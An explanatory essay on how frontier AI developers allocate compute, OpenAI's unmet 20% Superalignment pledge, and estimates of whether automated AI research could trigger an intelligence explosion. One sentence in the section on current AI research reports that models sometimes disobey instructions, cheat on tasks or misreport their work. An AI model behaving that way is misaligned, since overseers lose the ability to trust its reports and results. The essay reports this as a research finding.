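# Would a world with vast numbers of superhuman AI researchers still argue over compute as today's does?

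## How computing power is allocated today, and what the dispute is about

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) want more computing power than they can get. They bargain over it with suppliers and rivals, and teams within each company compete for a share. Governments also restrict who may buy it. Some of these companies are trying to build AI systems that can do AI research. People who take that aim seriously disagree about what would happen to the bargaining if the companies succeeded.

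One prediction, the persistence view, is that executives and officials would still argue over compute much as they do today. Machines would do much of the research, but chips and electricity would still be scarce, and somebody would still have to choose which project goes first. The rival prediction, the discontinuity view, is that research by vast numbers of AI systems would speed up progress so much that the actors, the timetable and the stakes would all change, and today's institutions would be a poor guide to what came next.

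### Compute and its uses

Compute is computing hardware and its running time. The hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do the enormous number of multiplications that AI models need. Analysts often measure different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia. Compute allocation is how compute is divided among uses, teams, companies or countries.

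AI developers use compute to train models, test research ideas and run trained models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and the final training run produces the model a company releases. Before the final run, researchers test ideas, mostly at smaller scale. The compute used for these tests is experiment compute. Inference means running a trained model, whether for paying customers or the company's own staff, so inference compute includes the compute that runs models doing research. An AI that does research needs inference compute to run and experiment compute to test its ideas.

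A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains the most capable AI models. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI system that does AI research better than the best human experts, though it could be mediocre at other work, such as law or negotiation. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

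No developer has yet claimed to have a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI. At least two frontier developers, then, are spending money to bring about the situation that the two views disagree about.

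### Inside a company

The best-described budget process is OpenAI's in 2023 and 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. In the case Kahn investigated, the vice president of research told a team that its requests had been denied, and the chief technology officer was among the decision-makers.

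Google has a formal process too, but its co-founder sometimes goes around it. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report that the paper carried in October 2026, describes Sergey Brin moving compute to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, had complained that long-term research got too little. These details come from unnamed insiders. The same report covers Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. This suggests that Google found computing power harder to replace than Shazeer.

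Developers rarely publish how much compute goes to each use, so this is harder to find out. The most complete breakdown is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from press reports of the company's spending: $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which raises the research figure for 2024 to $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) to $5 billion.

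Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted that into a rental cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the total at about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

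In 2024, roughly 7% of OpenAI's compute spending went to final training runs, 26% to serving users, and the remaining two-thirds to other R&D, including experiments, synthetic data generation, and models that were never released. These figures are uncertain because they come from September 2024 investor documents, so the last quarter is a projection, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

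Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two Chinese developers that had disclosed R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, again with wide error bars. Three companies is a small sample, but they differ a lot in size, country and business. In all three, most R&D compute went to finding out what works, which is the part of the budget a large AI workforce would draw on.

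Newer figures show how much the split of compute between research and customers can change. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute was divided about evenly between R&D and inference. For Anthropic, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* derives the compute shares below from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells stock in the United States.

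| Developer and period | Serving users | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The Anthropic rows have a gap because nobody outside the company knows how much free access to its model Claude costs. The two companies moved in opposite directions, and Anthropic did so while turning customers away. It told investors that demand consistently exceeded the compute it had. Tom's Hardware reports that both free and paying users faced message caps and slower service at peak hours. Anthropic still spent about two-thirds of an $8.95 billion half-year bill on R&D and its own use of Claude. It runs all its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

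Some of that internal use is already AI doing research work, so AI labour has begun to compete with other claims on a team's budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an autumn follow-up to the September post of the same name, reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trade was hypothetical, but 30% is a large share for researchers who habitually complain about having too little compute.

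### Between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sit inside parent companies that own enormous fleets, roughly a third of the world's AI compute between them according to Epoch AI, and the parents divide those fleets among frontier AI, cloud customers and other products. For December 2025 Epoch's median estimates are:

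| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals overlap so much that the order at the top is uncertain, but the growth is clearer. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical power of its fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI puts the rise in computing capacity at about seventeenfold.

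That growth has not ended the shortage. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60% over the past year, according to SemiAnalysis, a data firm cited by the Journal, even though the chip is several years old. Cloud providers that used to rent by the month now want multi-year contracts, often with 30% paid up front. One start-up needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. Among large buyers, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Google's parent Alphabet expects capital expenditure of up to $200 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure.

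Anthropic's filing gives the most detail on the contracts behind such numbers. Anthropic will lease Google-designed chips through Broadcom for about $161 billion. It has also committed at least $114.5 billion to Google itself up to July 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036. Anthropic says the Amazon deal secures up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, more than twice OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Anthropic can end these three contracts only if the other side defaults or commits a serious breach.

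Anthropic blacked out its own total, and nobody outside the company has a firm one. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower number than Tom's Hardware, which adds up the named deals to between $782 billion and $807 billion. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, such totals are not interchangeable, since some count firm obligations and others include spending that may never happen. On any of these counts, Anthropic has bet on revenue it does not have yet. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, more than twice the company's annualized revenue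 in the spring.

Rivals sell compute to each other when it suits both. In late March 2026 an Anthropic co-founder visited Elon Musk to negotiate for capacity that Musk's AI company controlled. SpaceX told investors that, under the resulting agreement, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side could withdraw on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October the arrangement had grown to a possible $120.5 billion. Anthropic also asked Meta for capacity, but after some debate Meta decided against it for the time being. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

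Bargaining power in this market comes from holding chips when others need them, and a long contract fixes some of that power for years. Contracts that run to 2033 or 2036 support the persistence view, because they are a reason to expect continuity in who holds compute. But the parties signed them without knowing whether AI systems would be doing the research halfway through the term, which weakens that support.

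### Between states

Governments influence compute allocation in two main ways, by controlling where chips may go and by controlling how fast data centres can get electricity.

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the limits several times. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed within them, including the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu, who use the H800 as their reference chip for MiniMax and Z.ai, note that it matches the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly to memory and between chips. In 2023 the US government restricted the H800 as well. Such rules directly affect how chips are allocated between countries, because they exclude buyers regardless of what those buyers would pay.

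The effect of export controls on any one developer is hard to isolate. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Export controls may explain some of that gap, but much of it would exist anyway because MiniMax and Z.ai are far smaller companies with far less capital.

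Export law can also apply to trained models. In 2026 Anthropic reported a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government with this power can restrict which models people run on the chips they already have, as well as the chips themselves.

Electricity supply is slower to expand. A data centre needs a grid connection and often new generation, and both can take years. Developers of large sites compete with each other, and with households, over who connects first and who pays for the upgrades. On 18 June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic had pledged in February to pay the full cost of grid upgrades for its own data centres, though it was still working out how to handle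 capacity it leases from other companies.

AI research could not remove these physical limits as fast as it might improve software. A better algorithm can spread through a company in days, but a substation needs permits and construction. The Journal's reporters found that regulation and political backlash were holding up construction, and that some start-up founders had learned not to count on promised capacity. One founder's deal for both capital and compute fell through when the supplier's data centre was late.

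### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team is one example of how a frontier developer allocates compute internally after making a public promise. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". That was a large share for a leading developer, and it became the best-known safety commitment in the industry.

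The body of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* is vaguer about who gets the 20%. In it, OpenAI commits the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, calls the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expects many other teams to contribute. The schedule is also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

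The words "secured to date" tie the promise to OpenAI's compute in July 2023, and its compute then grew very fast. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a fifth of which is about 21,000. That same 21,000 would have been about 5% of the roughly 386,000 OpenAI had by the end of 2024, and just over 1% of what it had by the end of 2025. If "secured" included chips on order, the base was larger and these percentages should be higher. Anyone who took "20% of OpenAI's compute" to mean a fifth of whatever the company had at the time was expecting many times more than the literal promise.

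The team then lost an ordinary budget fight. Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, said that it received far less than 20% through the quarterly budget and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

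Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike had already said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. That would mean the team lost its share of compute when it lost the one person with the standing to argue for it. One said the trouble had been there from the start, which would mean the public pledge carried little weight in budgeting even while its sponsor sat on the board. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI treated the 20% as fixed.

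Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. The line about many teams in the original 2023 announcement gives this some support, but "AI safety" is broader than the superintelligence alignment work for which the announcement promised the compute. The announcement also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. Counting that existing work towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to meet than it looked.

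The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary, it found that the team got around 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. That is far below a steady 20%, whichever base is used. It is also at or below what an even 5% a year would have given, since 5% of the 2023 stock is about 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would have shrunk from 5% of the fleet at the end of 2023 to a little over 1% a year later. But it fits the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source had suggested was possible, so OpenAI may not have broken the letter of its promise by May 2024, when three of the four years remained. The pledge was so loose that the company could refuse the team's requests, close the team and still say it was keeping its word.

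In August 2026, after pausing some of its frontier training, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that figure holds up, this overhead works differently from the earlier 20% pledge. It grows with the activity being monitored, and the people who want to run the job have to supply the compute for it, whereas the Superalignment team had to win its compute again every quarter.

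*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes what a checkable commitment would involve. Each company would log every workload in GPU-hours, sort the workloads into categories (serving customers, R&D that makes AI more capable, other R&D, safeguards, idle chips) and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research, and they concede that a determined company could misclassify work or buy compute elsewhere. Had OpenAI used such a system in 2023, there would have been a published figure for what the team received, but people would still have argued about how much it should have received.

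### Three questions inside the dispute

The persistence view is that compute would stay scarce, people would still decide how to use it, and their decisions would follow today's pattern. Each of these claims could be false even if the others were true. AI systems might take over the allocation of compute while it stayed scarce. People might stay in charge but allocate it in an unfamiliar way, for example by government order in an emergency. Someone who rejects the view should say which claims they expect to be false, because the evidence for each is different.

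Whether compute stays scarce depends on demand as much as supply. OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in two years, but the shortage persisted because the uses for compute grew too. Superhuman AI researchers could reduce demand by finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips, but they would also add to it, since they would need chips to run on and more to test their ideas. Which effect is larger depends partly on how many such researchers the available compute could run.

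**Would people still decide how compute is used?** At present they do. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Below that level, work is already shifting to agents. In the autumn report, the company estimated that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involve launching them. Launching a run uses compute, even if a person approved the budget. Human control could range from a manager setting priorities and leaving the details to agents, to one deciding only formally, by approving recommendations that nobody has time to check.

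An intelligence explosion could make today's process for allocating compute too slow. If AI progress ran twelve times faster than now, a quarterly budget would have to last through three years' worth of research at today's pace. The 90 days' notice in the contract between Anthropic and SpaceX would cover about as much. Companies could respond by meeting more often, or by letting AI systems handle routine allocation within limits that people set. Either might reasonably count as a faster version of the current process. Grid connections and ten-year supply contracts would be much harder to speed up, so a company might reallocate compute every day within a total it had fixed years before.

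## How many AI researchers the available compute could run

To estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run, analysts divide the amount of text its chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates while doing one day of a human researcher's work. Both numbers are rough, and the result means little unless the AI system can do a researcher's whole job.

### Twenty million researchers, with assumptions

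Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. To estimate how many tokens a researcher's day of work takes, they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both models and human experts have attempted. Models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough to run about 20 million AI researchers.

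The estimate of tokens per researcher-day could be off by about a factor of ten either way, so the number of AI researchers could range from 2 million to 200 million. In their main text, Chan and colleagues use the cautious end of that range and say at least millions. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers, so even the cautious figure would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

The method comes from Denain, Ho and Sevilla's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). They concluded that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. A model can write 500,000 tokens on a research problem and still fail to solve it, so the benchmark measures the compute needed for a day's attempt, not a day's useful work. Chan and colleagues deal with this by basing their figure on an assumed future AI system that does research as well as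 an expert and takes about as much compute to run as today's models.

The estimate also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute would go to research, though most of it now serves customers. If the company gave a tenth of it to research, the central figure would fall to 2 million, still far more than any developer's staff.

The estimate could shrink more if each AI researcher took more compute to run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reach a similar number by different reasoning. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. In March 2025 they estimated that number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy writing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. But they also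 describe a case in which the first expert-level systems have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, about as many as a frontier developer already has. This case is plausible because current models often do better when they spend much more compute on each problem.

Such a system probably wouldn't stay that expensive for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, a system that cost a thousand times too much would reach the assumed cost in about two years and eight months. Developers would also be buying more chips. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch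 AI's *Our latest work*. Research may not get cheaper as fast as answering benchmark questions does, but running cost looks more likely to delay a workforce of millions than to prevent it.

### How much AI research AI does now

Most of the figures on how far AI has taken over AI research come from the companies themselves. The most systematic is from Anthropic, which sorted its model R&D into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year, meaning that it did this share with only high-level human supervision. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic published only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't check the task list or the ratings.

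Anthropic also reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The difference between 80% and 26% makes sense if Claude writes most of the code for projects that people still direct. OpenAI's "research intern" is also the company's own claim.

METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task would take a skilled person and then checks whether a model can do it. The best models now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues say that, on a tentative extrapolation, AI would be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also note that models sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.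 An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than for the main programme.

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion yet. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, sets the threshold at the point where AI systems are good enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Using that paper, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from AI had not reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems were probably getting close. The condition about outside inputs is demanding because developers are still adding staff and chips quickly, so some of the progress that people credit to AI researchers would have happened anyway.

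### The feedback loop

Adding millions of AI researchers would give the pace of research a one-time increase. For the pace to keep rising, the researchers would have to improve the software enough that the same chips could run more or better researchers, who would then improve it again. Diminishing returns would slow this cycle, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model that measures progress in research papers. At the start, the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the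 workforce keeps doubling.

Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish those in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, each doubling takes less time than the last. The workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the work per doubling grows less than twofold and slows down if it grows more.

Economists describe this balance with a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do that work, so it takes 1.59 ÷ 2 = 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next four go like this:

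| Doubling of software | Days at r = 1.5 | Days at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 79 | 119 |
| Third | 63 | 141 |
| Fourth | 50 | 168 |
| Fifth | 40 | 200 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. They take about 11 months at r = 1.5 and two years at r = 0.8. At r = 1.5, any number of doublings takes less than 485 days in total, so the formula taken literally implies that software becomes infinitely efficient by day 485. Nobody in this literature seems to expect that, since software must have some physical limit.

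This example assumes that two million researchers get twice as much done in a day as one million. Real researchers duplicate each other's work, and some problems have to wait for the answers to others. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, allows for this with a parameter p. Doubling the parallel workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, and each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The table uses p = 1. Forethought's median is 0.3, partly because of duplication and partly because a larger workforce would have to share the same experiment compute.

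With p at 0.3 and r at 1.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 79%, so the doubling time halves after ten doublings instead of three. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, whatever the value of p, but p makes a large difference to how much warning people would get.

Even if r is below 1, software progress could still be fast for about a year. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They guess that this is somewhat similar to the yearly improvement of the best AI systems today, including the part that comes from more and better chips. But this progress would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

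### What the evidence says about r

Human researchers face diminishing returns too, so it's possible to estimate r before AI takes over the research. The usual method compares how fast a field's software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. An older estimate for computer chess, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho (2024), is lower.

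| Source | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and Forethought's is a judgement. All of them except the one for language models include values below 1, and the range for Ho and Whitfill's third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Most central estimates suggest acceleration, but there is too little data to establish it.

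The historical figures may also be biased. Compute grew very fast over the same years, so some of the progress these studies credit to researchers may have come from the extra compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. If compute did contribute this way, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical figures suggest. However, most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also have to estimate the number of researchers from the number of people who publish papers, which could bias the answer in either direction.

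Forethought's estimate of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as ones that need less compute, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Next they lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for ideas that only work on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits. Each step is reasonable, but none is well measured. Without the initial doubling, the same adjustments would give a result below 1.

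Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after full automation. In their scenario, a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, the amount of compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. They randomly sampled r, p, the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times, median 8) and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates).

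They put the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. They assume software has recently supplied about half of AI progress, so "three years" means six years of software progress. The 60% depends largely on the initial speed-up. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that rate, a year would bring eight years of software progress, more than the six required. A reader could therefore doubt that r is above 1 and still accept the 60%, but doubting the eightfold jump would be a good reason to choose a lower figure.

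The workforce would grow as the software improved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher quoted by Forethought, roughly estimates that six years' worth of overall progress would turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones at 120 times human speed.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They start from today's pace, with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

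The 76% depends on an unusual assumption about parallel work. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives the equivalent of p = 1.4, so twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models in this literature cap p at 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With Forethought's p of 0.3 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years instead of a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues leave out any initial jump from the arrival of millions of researchers, and including one would shorten both times. I would treat the year and a half as one scenario among several.

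Davidson is an author of the Forethought study, Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### How short a round of improvement can get

In practice, AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers find a better method, train or adjust a model with it, and put the new model to work. The calculations so far simplify this by treating improvement as continuous, as though each small gain immediately fed back into the research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it largely determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

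Progress could approach infinity at a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would fit, because they add up to one year. If the rounds instead lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they would still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total length to stay finite. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date, however large the gain in each round.

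It seems very likely that each round of AI improvement has a minimum length. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. Developers can change some things faster, such as the software tools around a model, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI shortened each round, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally level off.

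Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year, with many of the same dangers. The length of the shortest round still matters for institutions, because a quarterly compute budget could keep pace with three-month rounds but not with three-day ones.

Ord's analysis also implies that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and it would be stronger evidence if generation times were also falling fast.

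### Why more copies may not be enough

The workforce estimate assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. The standard economic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as implausible that enough copies of a mediocre AI would do better than Radford.

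His alternative divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. He calls AI's share of the tasks "capability" and its output per unit of compute on them "efficiency". The tasks complement each other, so fast work on one can't fully make up for slow work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 when the scarcer input limits output. Nobody has estimated σ for this case, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation.

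**If efficiency improves but capability does not**, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Even unlimited AI labour could raise output to at most 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff would produce alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI can do half the tasks, that ceiling is about six times, even with twenty million AI researchers. At 90% it is about 370 times. Anthropic's 26% isn't quite the same measure as α, but using it would give a ceiling of only about two times.

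**If capability improves but efficiency does not**, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to run all of it. The AI workforce stays the same size while new ideas get harder to find, so progress eventually slows. An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower of the two limits the rate of progress.

Tadepalli turns this into two versions of r, one for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he pools four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at frontier developers grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these two rates (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

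Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more compute. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, based on how human working time divides between short and long tasks in METR's test suite. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

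The 3.45 may leave less margin than it appears to, because the conversion relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. Real research projects can take months, and they lack the clear goals and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. If long projects make up more of research than this sample suggests, each doubling of the horizon automates less of what remains.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the value of each input from its plausible range. In 49% of them, capability and efficiency both improved fast enough to produce an explosion. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs, so he considers it the likely bottleneck.

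The result therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's four sources give rates from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in cost comes only partly from better software. It also reflects better chips, changes in pricing, and the practice of spending more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. If software accounted for the whole fall, the efficiency returns would be near 3. The share that does come from software is one of the most useful things the companies could disclose.

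### Why 49% is not a forecast

Tadepalli's 49% is a share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. He writes that it "is not the probability of an SIE" (a software intelligence explosion). Someone who chose different ranges, or weighted the four efficiency estimates differently, would get a different share from the same model.

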